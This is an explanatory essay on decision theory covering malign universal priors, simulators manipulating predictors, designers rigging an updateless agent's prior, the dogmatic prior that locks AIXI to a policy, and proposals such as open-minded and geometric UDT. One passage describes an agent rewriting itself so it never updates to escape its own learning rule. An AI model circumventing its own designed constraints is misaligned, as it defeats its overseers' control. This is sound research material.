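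Wyeth thinks causal decision theorists are safer than this suggests, because they make concessions only to a universe they believe they are in, and experience should correct a mistaken belief. The participant objected that experience can't help if the simulations are indistinguishable from reality. Wyeth answered that an agent can tell them apart once a promised reward fails to arrive, although a threat can stay credible longer because an agent that obeys never finds out whether the threat was genuine. The participant replied that by then the agent might already have done something irreversible, such as handing over power.

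Experience gives an updateless agent no such protection.

### How many bits does Adversaria need?

Wyeth had rejected the malign-prior argument because he thought that if a good predictor takes simulators seriously, people should too. He came to accept part of it because a universal prior doesn't favor the hypothesis that its data come from a predictor inside the universe over the hypothesis that they come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The program for the real Predictoria therefore has to use some bits to point to a planet with life on it. The program for Adversaria can leave out most of these bits, because Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only worlds where someone is making decisions.

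Dai compared the two programs on the assumption that both worlds have the same physics:

- The program for the real planet describes the laws of physics, Predictoria's starting conditions and the planet's location.
- The program for a simulation describes the laws of physics, Adversaria's starting conditions and the simulation's location.

The simulators and their technology develop from the starting conditions, so specifying them takes no extra bits. Dai concluded that the two programs would be about equally long. If Adversaria ran a trillion simulations, the simulations would together far outweigh the real planet.

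Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations makes Adversaria a trillion times as likely as running one. That is compatible with a trillion simulations having more total weight than one. Hutter's estimates imply that locating the Earth takes about 78 bits. If locating each simulation also takes 78 bits, a trillion of them (about 2^40) together get 2^(−38) of Adversaria's weight, while the real planet gets 2^(−78) of Predictoria's. But Adversaria could get the same weight from a single simulation that takes 38 bits to locate. However many simulations it runs, their total weight can't exceed Adversaria's own.

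The program for a simulation may also need some bits to specify when the simulators intervene. Wyeth points out that few moments have short descriptions, so likely interventions must become rarer over time. Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation, though this could take many years. Dai had argued that the simulations needn't lose weight in this way, because the simulators can stop each one soon after they intervene and start another from an untouched copy.

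Wyeth lists six things that the argument requires of Adversaria. The second column of the table covers whether trade with an updateless agent requires them too.

| Demand on Adversaria | Needed for trade with an updateless agent? |
|---|---|
| It is computationally simple | Yes, if the prior favours simple worlds |
| Intelligent life evolves there, instead of being written into the program | Yes, because writing it in would take many more bits |
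| Life evolves fairly quickly, because it takes more bits to point to late moments | Only if the prior counts the bits needed for location |
| Its inhabitants care a lot about influencing other possible worlds | Yes |
| They have enough computing power to run the simulations | No, but they must be able to predict the agent's policy |
| They coordinate with other worlds that are trying to do the same | Only if their requests conflict |

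Predictoria also has to be computable, and preferably simple, and whoever uses the prior there has to be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. One of his reasons is that Adversaria loses probability as time passes, but that doesn't help an updateless agent.

A review posted under Xu's essay argues that the danger extends beyond Solomonoff's prior to any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, can work out what other universes are likely to contain, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. The reviewer thinks the best defence is probably to remove the last feature. A prior over worlds does this, and it removes the advantage that simulations get from being easy to locate. But it doesn't stop an updateless agent from accepting offers from simple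 worlds.

### Other replies to the argument

Some of Wyeth's readers think the known limits on a universal predictor's total error rule out serious manipulation. Others answer that manipulators can predict accurately for years and save their errors for the few decisions that matter. A 300-bit limit would allow about thirty predictions that give the true outcome a probability of only one in a thousand. These limits apply to predictions and don't constrain the terms of a trade.

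Another suggestion is that an agent should refuse to do what simulators want, because they would then have no reason to simulate it. The objection was that an agent can't decide to ignore its own beliefs, since it needs them to work out what situation it is in. This is a serious problem for an updateful agent, which has to act on its current probabilities. An updateless agent can adopt a policy of ignoring threats, and this may well be the best policy by its prior, because there is no point in threatening an agent that won't respond. But it has no similar reason to turn down an offer that would make it better off by its prior.

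The blogger nostalgebraist raised more basic doubts in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). One objection in that discussion was that the argument only works if understanding a prior well enough to control its predictions takes much less computing power than using it. One reply was that such gaps are very common, because nearly every problem has several algorithms, some far more efficient than others. Trade with an updateless agent faces a similar difficulty, because possible partners have to predict what the agent would do.

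### What has to exist

Much of this works even if the exploiting agents don't exist, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation will act on that belief either way.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The exploiters change what an updateful agent does | Their world keeps some weight after the agent updates |
| The exploiters change what an updateless agent does | Their world has weight in the prior |
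| They study the agent's prior and choose an offer | They do so in their own possible world |
| The agent is in one of their simulations | They exist |
| They keep their promise to the agent | They exist |
| The agent's actions promote their values in its own world | Only the agent has to exist |

Matolcsi's Oracle relies on the claim that simulated Oracles outnumber real ones, a claim about what exists. If nobody is running the simulations, the Oracle has made a false prediction. An updateless agent that gives up its resources for Adversaria may not have made any false prediction, because it can give them up while knowing that Adversaria doesn't exist.

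## Priors chosen by a designer, and how they can be rigged

An agent's designer has to pick its prior, and may have particular deals in mind. A prior is rigged if the designer picks it to steer the agent's deals towards outcomes they want.

### Weights can do the work of values

An updateless agent ranks policies by the sum of P(w) × U(p, w) over all worlds. If a designer multiplies one world's weight by k and divides every utility in that world by k, each product stays the same, and so does every choice. (The weights may no longer add up to 1, but dividing them all by their new total doesn't affect the ranking.)

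Suppose an agent in A's world can give up 1 unit of value, and a partner in B's world would then make something worth 3 units to the agent. With even weights, the trade is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A designer who wants the agent to refuse could make it care only a quarter as much about what happens in B's world, so that the trade is worth −0.125. Or she could leave its values alone and give B's world a weight of 0.2, so that the trade is worth −0.2. The two agents would make the same choice in every trade between these worlds. The second change is easier to overlook, because setting a probability looks like a technical matter.

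Prior weights give a designer less precise control over an agent than utilities do. A weight scales everything in a world by the same factor, so it can't make an agent that likes gardens prefer weeds. But the designer can get around much of this limit by giving weight to worlds where the agent benefits from behaving as she wants.

A designer gains less from doing this to an updateful agent, because the evidence soon removes most worlds along with their weights.

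Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, noticed in 2009 that an agent's probabilities and utilities can be changed together without changing its preferences. Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* credits Jeffrey and Bolker with a similar earlier observation and calls the result Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. The paper gives each event E two coordinates, its probability P(E) and the product Q(E) = P(E) × V(E), where V(E) is the expected utility if E happens. The agent prefers events with a higher ratio of Q to P. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker had stated axioms that guarantee such a ratio of two measures. If we draw each event as an arrow from the origin, with P horizontal and Q vertical, the agent prefers arrows with a higher slope. Turning all the arrows by the same angle keeps them in the same order, provided none passes the vertical, but it changes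 both the probabilities and the utilities.

In Demski's example, a traveller must choose between a left and a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The table shows the effect of turning the arrows by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities so they add up to 1.

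| Path and world | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.52 |

Before the rotation, the left path is worth 0.25 on average and the right path −0.25. Afterwards they are worth 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller goes left under both descriptions. But under the second, going left is strong evidence for being in Right World.

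One of Demski's readers called this a cool mathematical trick and asked why anyone should think it was more than that. Another pointed out that a traveller can rule out the second description if they believe the path taken has no bearing on which world is actual. That objection does limit the rotation, but it doesn't affect the simpler exchange, because multiplying a whole world's weight by k leaves the path and the world independent.

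Nesov concludes that the prior is half of an agent's preferences, so nobody can fully settle which prior is right without also settling what the agent should value.

### The dogmatic prior

The strongest result on what a prior alone can do comes from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). It concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had proposed as a model of general intelligence. AIXI is updateful. After each action, it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, conditions on what it has seen, and picks the next action with the highest expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Its prior gives some weight to every environment whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and the weighted average of these environments is called a universal mixture.

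The theorem shows that for any computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and number ε above zero, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and continuing to follow it has an expected value above ε under ξ. Values are discounted averages on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the discount weights have a finite sum.

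To prove it, Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new mixture ξ′ gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. The weights may add up to less than 1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so experience can't change the odds between them, and the agent keeps assigning ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε). If it deviates, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, while following π is worth more than ε.

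With ε = 0.01, the agent always gives the threat a probability of about 99%. It can disobey only if it expects a value of 0.01 or less from obeying. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because the fear of hell can hold the agent to any dogma. This prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, earning 1/3 on average, even though random guessing would earn 1/2. For an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, at least as long as the agent has followed it so far.

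*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments. The proof pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically until the agent deviates from π, and then sends the agent to hell. The prior gives the twins much more weight than the originals.

The threat works because the agent never tests it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* proposed a learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try other actions. When hell doesn't follow, the agent conditions on this and stops believing in ν.

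### Threats from worlds that the agent has ruled out

Replacing AIXI with an updateless agent makes no difference if the environments stay the same. They respond only to what the agent has done, not to what it would have done after other observations, so nothing in one world depends on what the agent does in another. The learning phase frees the updateless agent too, because nothing it does after a harmless deviation can affect its reward in ν.

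The updateless agent becomes much easier to control once the prior includes worlds with predictors. Let T be a world in which a predictor gives the agent a reward of 1 if its policy is to obey π in one particular situation in another world, and 0 otherwise. T can look nothing like the other world. An agent that finds itself in that situation may have known from its first observation that it wasn't in T, and AIXI would have dismissed T at that point. An updateless agent still counts T at its prior weight t. If the prior gave the situation a probability of s, and deviating there would gain the agent d, it obeys if

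t > s × d.

Since d can't exceed 1, a weight just above s is always enough. If the prior gives the situation a chance of one in a million, a weight slightly above one in a million is enough for T to control what the agent does there.

Unlike AIXI, the agent can't break free when obeying becomes bad enough. AIXI can because obeying then brings it very little reward in ν, but the reward in T stays the same however badly things go for the agent in the actual world. A learning phase doesn't help either, because the agent already knows it isn't in T.

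T is in effect a Lizard World that somebody built on purpose. A policy of ignoring threats doesn't protect the agent from T, because the predictor there follows its program whether or not the threat succeeds. The designer's main difficulty is that she has to know in advance which situation she wants to control.

### How a designer's knowledge gets into the prior

A designer who just wants the agent to keep its resources can achieve this without threats by giving the worlds of merely possible partners too little weight in the prior. She can identify those worlds if she knows which world is actual.

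Suppose a designer has seen the coin in a counterfactual mugging land tails. She builds an agent whose prior gives heads a probability of 0.001, below the threshold of 1/101, so it refuses to pay Omega. The agent is still updateless by definition, but the designer has already conditioned its prior on what she saw. In general, if she observes o and gives the agent the prior P(w | o), it will act like an updateful agent that conditioned on o and then stopped updating.

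Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* shows how much agents can lose by having this kind of knowledge. If the millionth digit of pi is odd, an agent that wants only paperclips controls a universe that could hold 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit is even, an agent that wants only staples controls a universe that could hold 10^10 staples or 10^20 paperclips. Before working out the digit, both would agree that whoever has control should hand it over, because each would then have an even chance of getting 10^20 of what it wants instead of 10^10. Once they know the digit, the agent in control has nothing to gain from the deal. One commenter observed that knowing the digit seems to make the problem worth less, whatever the digit is. Writing the digit into the agents' priors would prevent the deal in the same way.

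Whether a designer wants her agent to pay also depends on what she knows. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers someone who has to write an agent's decision algorithm before she can calculate the digit. If she thinks odd and even are equally likely, she probably wants the agent to pay later, even when it has a proof that it has lost. Once she has calculated the digit and found that paying is a pure loss, she no longer has that reason to want it to pay, unless she is updateless herself.

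The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a standard that would count against priors of this kind. He thinks rational priors should also lead to true beliefs if things had turned out differently. A prior that gives a probability of 1 to every actual truth is perfectly accurate, but it would lead agents in many other possible situations to wildly false beliefs. The prior with 0.001 for heads also does badly, because it would badly mislead an agent in the heads world.

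### A game between two designers

In one example game, a fair coin decides which of two agents, A and B, exists. The one that exists can give up 1 unit, as measured by its own values, to produce 3 units as measured by the other's. Each agent has a designer who wants that agent's values to be satisfied.

An agent pays if paying has a higher expected value under its prior than not paying, assuming the other agent would do the same. If it gives the other agent's world weight x, paying is worth 3x − (1 − x), so it pays only if x is more than 1/4. The table shows each side's expected payoff before the coin toss.

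| Priors | B's policy | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both even | Pay | 1 | 1 |
| Only A's is rigged | Pay regardless | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both rigged | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Only A's is rigged | Pay only an A whose prior is even | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, B mispredicts A, perhaps because it knows A's decision rule but not A's prior, and so assumes an even one. B then gives A something and gets nothing in return.

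If neither agent can check the other's prior, A's designer does better by rigging A's prior, whatever B's designer does. Rigging raises A's payoff from 1 to 1.5 if B's prior is even, and from −0.5 to 0 if B's is rigged. B's designer is in the same position, so both rig and both get 0. The designers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though their agents could have cooperated.

If B pays only an A whose prior is even, A's designer loses a payoff of 1 by rigging the prior and gains nothing. B doesn't have to judge perfectly. Suppose it catches a rigged prior with probability d and mistakes an honest one for a rigged one with probability f. Rigging is worth 1.5(1 − d), and honesty is worth 1 − 1.5f, so honesty is at least as good when d exceeds f by 1/3 or more.

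Under a simplicity prior, a designer can rig A by adding just two bits to the description of B's world. This changes the odds from even to 4 to 1 against B's world, giving it a weight of 0.2. A less greedy designer could keep the deal and improve its terms by shifting the weights less.

These payoffs are averages over both results of the toss, and a designer who already knows that A exists may not care about the averages. The 3 units from B would have come in a world that she knows isn't actual, so rigging the prior saves her 1 unit and B's refusal loses her nothing. Her reasoning is the same as Armstrong's complaint about insurance that arrives too late. B's checks therefore deter only a designer who chooses the prior before she knows the result, or one who is updateless herself.

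### A designer who means well

A designer with good intentions still has to pick a prior. Demski asks an imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* to suppose that we have discovered the correct human utility function and know how to build a working updateless agent that maximises it, and that we only have to decide on the prior.

Demski first asks about a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's. The critic rejects it because the agent would sacrifice human interests to worlds that people don't believe in. Giving the agent the correct utility function wouldn't prevent this. If prior and utility together make up one set of preferences, a utility function that is correct with a human prior can be quite wrong with Solomonoff's. A broad prior does leave the designer fewer decisions, though she still has to choose a reference machine.

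The critic would prefer the agent to have exactly its designer's prior. The prior shouldn't be too broad, but it also shouldn't include so much information that the agent passes up trades the designer would happily endorse. Using her prior avoids the mismatch between weights and values, but it is hard to say what her prior is. Her current probabilities reflect everything she has seen, including coins that landed tails. To recover a prior, she would have to decide whether to remove only the results of the coin tosses or also her knowledge of the laws of physics and of her own existence.

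The designer might also see no reason to remove any of her knowledge from the prior. The critic cites work by Ben Levinstein showing that an agent that values beliefs by the decisions they lead to will tend to rate its own beliefs highest. An updateful designer who asks which prior would work best in the world as she knows it may therefore install her current beliefs as the prior, putting everything she knows into it without intending to rig it.

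Demski replies that Levinstein's argument assumes the agent can write down the alternative beliefs in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than her own without knowing what they are. Similarly, a designer could defer to a prior that she hasn't yet worked out.

So the critic next suggests having the agent study humans and estimate their prior, but soon finds that the agent can't be updateless about this estimate. Suppose people have narrowed their prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is right, though a superintelligent agent could. An agent that gave each candidate a 50% chance and never updated might cause what people would regard as a catastrophe.

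The earlier deal, in which the agent pays 1 unit for a return of 3, shows how this could happen. Suppose the first candidate gives the partner's world a weight of 0.01 and the second gives it 0.8. The average is 0.405, which is above 1/4, so the agent pays. If the first candidate is right, people would judge this policy to be worth −0.96, and an agent that had learned that this candidate was right would have refused the deal.

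The estimate seems the best of the three options, provided the agent can keep correcting it. It draws on more people than the designer's own prior does, and it should fit a human utility function better than Solomonoff's prior would. But it isn't neutral between worlds, because the agent can study only actual people, not merely possible ones, and actual people have an interest in giving their own world a lot of weight. The designer could also steer the result by choosing whom to study and how to turn their answers into weights.

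Demski thinks people are in the same position as this agent, because we are also still working out which prior to use. A designer has to choose a prior before the agent exists, so she gets no help from the argument by Demski's critic that an agent must trust its own prior. Demski concludes that she needs to judge priors by more than their accuracy.

### What outsiders could check

Observers could start by checking the agent's choices for signs of a rigged prior. In a counterfactual mugging with a price of $100 and a fair coin, an agent with an even prior pays for any reward above $100. If the agent pays only for rewards above $400, it acts as though heads had a weight of 0.2. But its designer could say that it gives heads a weight of 0.5 and cares less about money in the heads world, and observers couldn't refute her from its choices in the mugging. Which explanation is true matters to anyone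 trying to decide whether the designer has cheated, but not to a partner, who goes unpaid either way.

Observers also learn little from coin tests about how the agent weighs worlds with different laws of physics, and a careful rigger might change the prior there.

If the designer publishes the prior, crude rigging is easy to spot, such as a dogmatic prior that gives most of its weight to one environment built around a single policy. Leike and Hutter consider a more general test, which accepts a reference machine only if it and a standard machine can imitate each other with short translators. By their estimate, the machine behind a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, which takes few bits if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. They add that the test only moves the problem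 to the choice of the standard machine. The test would also be unlikely to detect the two-bit change in the game.

The symmetry of the game allows a better test, because swapping the labels A and B changes a rigged prior but not an even one. Few real cases are so symmetrical, but observers could also ask when the designer fixed the prior, because she can't have included the result of a coin toss that hadn't happened yet. This wouldn't reveal whether she had used facts she already knew, such as the laws of physics.

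Only people in the designer's own world can use these checks. B can't inspect A's prior or look up when someone chose it, so it has to predict what A's designer would do. As in Armstrong's example of a million humans, one person's honesty or cheating will hardly affect that prediction.

### Chosen and inherited priors

People also have priors that they didn't choose. Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that a prior can be irrational to keep because of its origin. If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that an experiment on your brain had caused this belief, you might well think you should drop it.

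Hanson turns this into a condition he calls pre-rationality. An agent should have beliefs about how it came to have its prior, called its pre-prior. If it updates the pre-prior on the fact that it received this particular prior, it should get that same prior back. An agent that meets this condition has to believe that its prior would have given an event a higher probability only in situations where the event really was more likely. Genes for optimism wouldn't make a prior vary in this way, because siblings would inherit them by chance.

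A designer who picks a prior at random does no better. In *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's prerationality*, Dai imagines a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether an AI will give heads a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 on a second, unrelated toss. To be pre-rational, the AI would have to believe that the result of the first toss affects the chances in the second, which it knows is false.

Another example from the same discussion suggests that pre-rationality may be too strict. A lottery awards an AI construction kit to Rational Riana, whose AI gives each ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. The kit could have gone to Superstitious Sally, whose AI would have given Sally's next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. It seems reasonable for Riana's AI to regard Sally's as mistaken. But Hanson confirmed that an agent isn't pre-rational, as he defines it, if it believes a crazy programmer would have given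 it crazy beliefs.

The condition is also unsuited to detecting rigged priors. A designer who finds out which of A and B exists, and gives that world all the weight, produces a perfectly accurate prior about which world is actual. Hanson wants priors to be accurate, but an agent with this prior won't trade with merely possible partners.

Such a partner cares more about whether the prior was shaped to exploit it. The random part of genetic inheritance wasn't shaped that way. Evolution as a whole is less clear, because it favoured creatures that did well in the actual world and may have left them inclined to ignore all other possible worlds. A designer can do more harm than either, because she can foresee a particular deal and set the prior's weights to take advantage of it. She can also do better than evolution by fixing the prior before she learns anything that would tempt her to rig it.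 Even a prior chosen this carefully is partly inherited. Dai notes that the priors of any AIs we build will reflect some of evolution's randomness, because that randomness has already influenced their builders.

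## Proposals for fixing or revising the prior

A designer who distrusts every prior she could write down today might let the agent revise its prior later. But an agent that revises its prior on everything it observes is updateful, and does nothing for merely possible partners. Several proposals therefore try to allow only some revisions. They differ in what may change the prior, and so in which partners the agent still trades with.

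### When new possibilities come to mind

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that an updateless agent should revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. The agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of the possibility. It then follows the best policy by that prior, among the policies that fit what it has already done. The agent keeps the worlds that its evidence has ruled out, so this revision isn't conditioning.

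Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first and knows her policy. A normal predictor swerves if she would dare whatever it did, and dares if she would swerve in response. A crazy predictor always dares. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. If the prior gives a crazy predictor probability c, her expected payoff is −10c if she always dares and −1 if she swerves whenever the predictor dares, so she should always dare if c is below 1/10.

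Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she plans to dare. When the predictor dares, the possibility occurs to her. A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan and risk a crash. (If it had instead discovered a rule forbidding its planned move, the old plan would give it no guidance.) An open-minded Alice asks what weight she should have given crazy predictors at the start, and she swerves if the answer is 0.2.

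A normal predictor can exploit this by daring just to give her the idea. Alice then gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. They would accept the exploitation. That seems right if Alice trusts the revised prior, because under that prior she loses 1 on average by swerving and 2 by always daring. A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent gives up no expected value under the prior it now thinks it should have started with.

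The same rule lets an agent begin trading with a partner it already knows doesn't exist. Suppose the agent gives its own world a weight of 0.6 and the worlds of two possible partners 0.3 and 0.1. It then thinks of a third kind of partner, whose world it decides should have had a weight of 0.2 from the start. A rule called reverse Bayesianism preserves the ratios between the old weights, so they become 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. The agent's terms with its old partners stay the same, although the new partner may compete with them for the agent's resources. Macé and colleagues cite philosophers who doubt that this rule always holds, since becoming aware of something can itself be evidence about the older possibilities.

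Under this proposal, an agent has a principled reason to stop trading with a partner only if it changes its mind about how to set priors. The 2023 post leaves this reflection for future work, but a co-author later wrote that the original idea included it. For example, an agent that replaced a speed prior with one based on description length would recalculate every weight and might reverse the terms of its deals. Lizard World would keep its influence even after the agent learned it was on Earth, and would lose it only if the agent came to think that a reasonable prior gives Lizard World almost no weight.

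People in the actual world can give an agent new ideas, which merely possible partners can't do. One commenter pointed out that agents could change each other's priors by acting in unexpectedly crazy ways. How much harm this does depends on how the agent weights new possibilities. Under a rule that Macé and colleagues mention only as an unrealistic illustration, Alice would split her weight evenly between the types of predictor she could think of, so crazy predictors would get a weight of 1/2 as soon as she thought of them. People could gain influence over an agent that used this rule just by describing new partners who share their goals. A weight based on simplicity would be harder to inflate.

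An open-minded agent may also miss out on some trades. A partner has to predict the agent's policy, and a fixed policy is easier to simulate than one that changes as the agent thinks of new things. Macé and colleagues list this among the reasons an open-minded agent might make itself closed-minded.

### A mugging that never ends

An open-minded agent still ignores ordinary evidence. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that it can do so for too long. In his example, Omega tosses a fair coin once, it lands tails, and Omega then asks the agent for $100 every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. By the prior, paying in any given week has an expected value of $4,950, so an updateless agent pays every week forever. (Demski assumes that the agent can afford it and that it discounts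 later money, which keeps the totals finite.) He suspects that many people who would happily pay in the first week would feel like fools by the hundredth, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the result of conditioning it on everything observed up to time n. Demski defines two conditions:

- Eventual Learning: at each time t, the agent does what an updateless agent with the prior P_f(t) would do, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.
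- Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all of the agent's decisions maximise expected utility by Pₙ.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent eventually stops paying. Suppose it sees the coin in week 1, and f(t) is t/10 rounded down. In weeks 1 to 9 it still uses P₀, so it pays a total of $900. From week 10 it uses P₁ or a later distribution, which includes the result of the toss, so it refuses. Omega foresees this and would have paid only $90,000 on heads. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the agent can go on paying, because the probabilities it acts on never include the latest toss. This is why Demski wants a delay; with f(t) = t, the agent would be updateful.

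Learning-UDT is stricter, and no agent that starts with even odds on the coin can satisfy it in the endless mugging, because paying in every future week is best under P₀ and refusing is best under P₁. An acceptable prior has to limit how long the payoff in one world can depend on what the agent does in another. For example, it could give almost no probability to Omega still paying out after a year. Refusing from then on would then be best whether or not the agent had conditioned on the toss. Demski leaves open whether any prior can meet the condition and still be rich enough to learn from.

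Eventual Learning removes the lizards, but it also ends profitable trades. Every merely possible partner loses its claim some time after the evidence rules it out, and a partner who predicts this stops giving at the same point. Partners who want something done early lose the least. Until the agent has learned from its evidence, strange worlds in its prior can still influence its actions, including irreversible ones. A designer can exploit the rule through f, which determines how long each partner's claim lasts.

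The agent also has a reason to get around its own rule. In week 1 it can foresee that it will stop paying in week 10, and according to P₀ each refusal costs it $4,950. So it would prefer to set up a trust fund that pays Omega every week, or to rewrite itself so that it never updates. The imaginary critic in Demski's essay makes the same complaint about any rule that updates. The critic adds that building a limit on cross-world dependence into the prior is self-deception unless reality has such a limit too. Demski concedes that reality may not, but defends the limit as an assumption that makes learning possible, much as someone who learns by exploring must assume that the world contains no fatal traps. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many of these dependences at once. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

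It is also unclear how far updateless agents would stay as they are. A design "tiles" if agents that have it choose to preserve it in themselves and their successors. In 2024, Demski knew of no proof that updateless agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to that work because it limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Armstrong noticed that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but he didn't show that they tile.

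Results of this kind may need to assume that an earlier agent and a later one facing the same choice have the same trade partners. A reader of Demski's 2024 essay doubted this. The reader argued that a human who decides whether to program an AI to do something probably decides in parallel with other humans and other evolved species, while a superintelligence that faces the same choice a thousand years later, with a computer the size of Jupiter, probably decides in parallel with other superintelligences. Because their trade partners would differ, the human might not want the superintelligence to choose on the basis of the superintelligence's partners. Demski agreed that the assumption is a big one, but he expects that a case for updateless choice will need something like it.

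### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent could limit a strange world's influence from the start, rather than wait for it to run out, by treating the hypotheses in its prior as parties to a negotiation. Demski gives a small example in which Omega will make the same offer five times on one coin toss. The agent has $500 and chooses the policy that maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails.

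| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an ordinary updateless agent would pay all five times. This assumes that both sides would get nothing if they failed to agree. If each side would instead keep its $500, the tails side would refuse to pay, since the heads side has nothing to offer it. Demski suggests that the tails side might still agree to a few payments as part of a larger deal.

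*Geometric UDT* turns this idea into a general rule. The prior is a mixture of hypotheses Hᵢ, and the fallback policy π_b is whatever an updateful agent would do. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

Π (E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)), multiplied over all hypotheses,

where E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of π if Hᵢ is true. Each factor is what a hypothesis gains over the fallback, and no hypothesis may lose. (As a commenter pointed out, two losses would otherwise multiply into a gain.)

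For the nosy puppy and rainbow hypotheses, the fallback is to make puppies or rainbows, whichever matters in the actual world. This policy is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. The rule forbids making rainbows everywhere because that would be worth 0 under the puppy hypothesis. No other policy is better than the fallback under both hypotheses, so the agent learns which values are correct and acts on them.

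The next case is an illustration in which trade between the hypotheses is possible. An agent has one set of values in world A and another in world B, and each set covers what happens in both worlds. In either world, the agent can give up to 1 unit of what it values there to produce 3 units of what it values in the other. The prior gives A a weight of 0.9. One version of Demski's rule raises each factor to the power of its hypothesis's weight, so that more likely hypotheses count for more.

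| Rule | Given in A | Given in B | Gain by A's values | Gain by B's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility by the prior | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Product of gains | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Product of gains, weighted | 0.6 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The unweighted product reflects the 9 to 1 odds only through the fallback, which here is to give nothing in either world. An ordinary updateless agent would also accept the weighted product's result if its prior gave A 0.75 and B 0.25. Bargaining therefore amounts to choosing a new prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior that the agent started with.

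Under this rule, a merely possible partner keeps its influence if it can offer something to the hypotheses that would lose out from that influence. Worlds that only make demands get nothing. This would exclude most lizards, but not those of Lizard World, which reward updateful behaviour. Because the fallback is updateful, the agent would lose their reward by paying Omega. Lizard World could therefore veto the payment, however small its weight, as long as it counted as a separate hypothesis. In 2024, Demski hoped that bargaining would justify mostly ignoring such worlds because they are too greedy.

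The result also depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails belong to one hypothesis, paying in a single counterfactual mugging has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays. If they are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses. In a 2026 essay, Demski suggests that the division should follow the agent's uncertainty about what it might care about. An agent with no such uncertainty would be an ordinary updateless agent, and one with a very fine division would act like an updateful agent. Somebody who cares only about the actual world could then refuse Omega without making a mistake, because how the coin landed would be part of their uncertainty about what they care about. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details.

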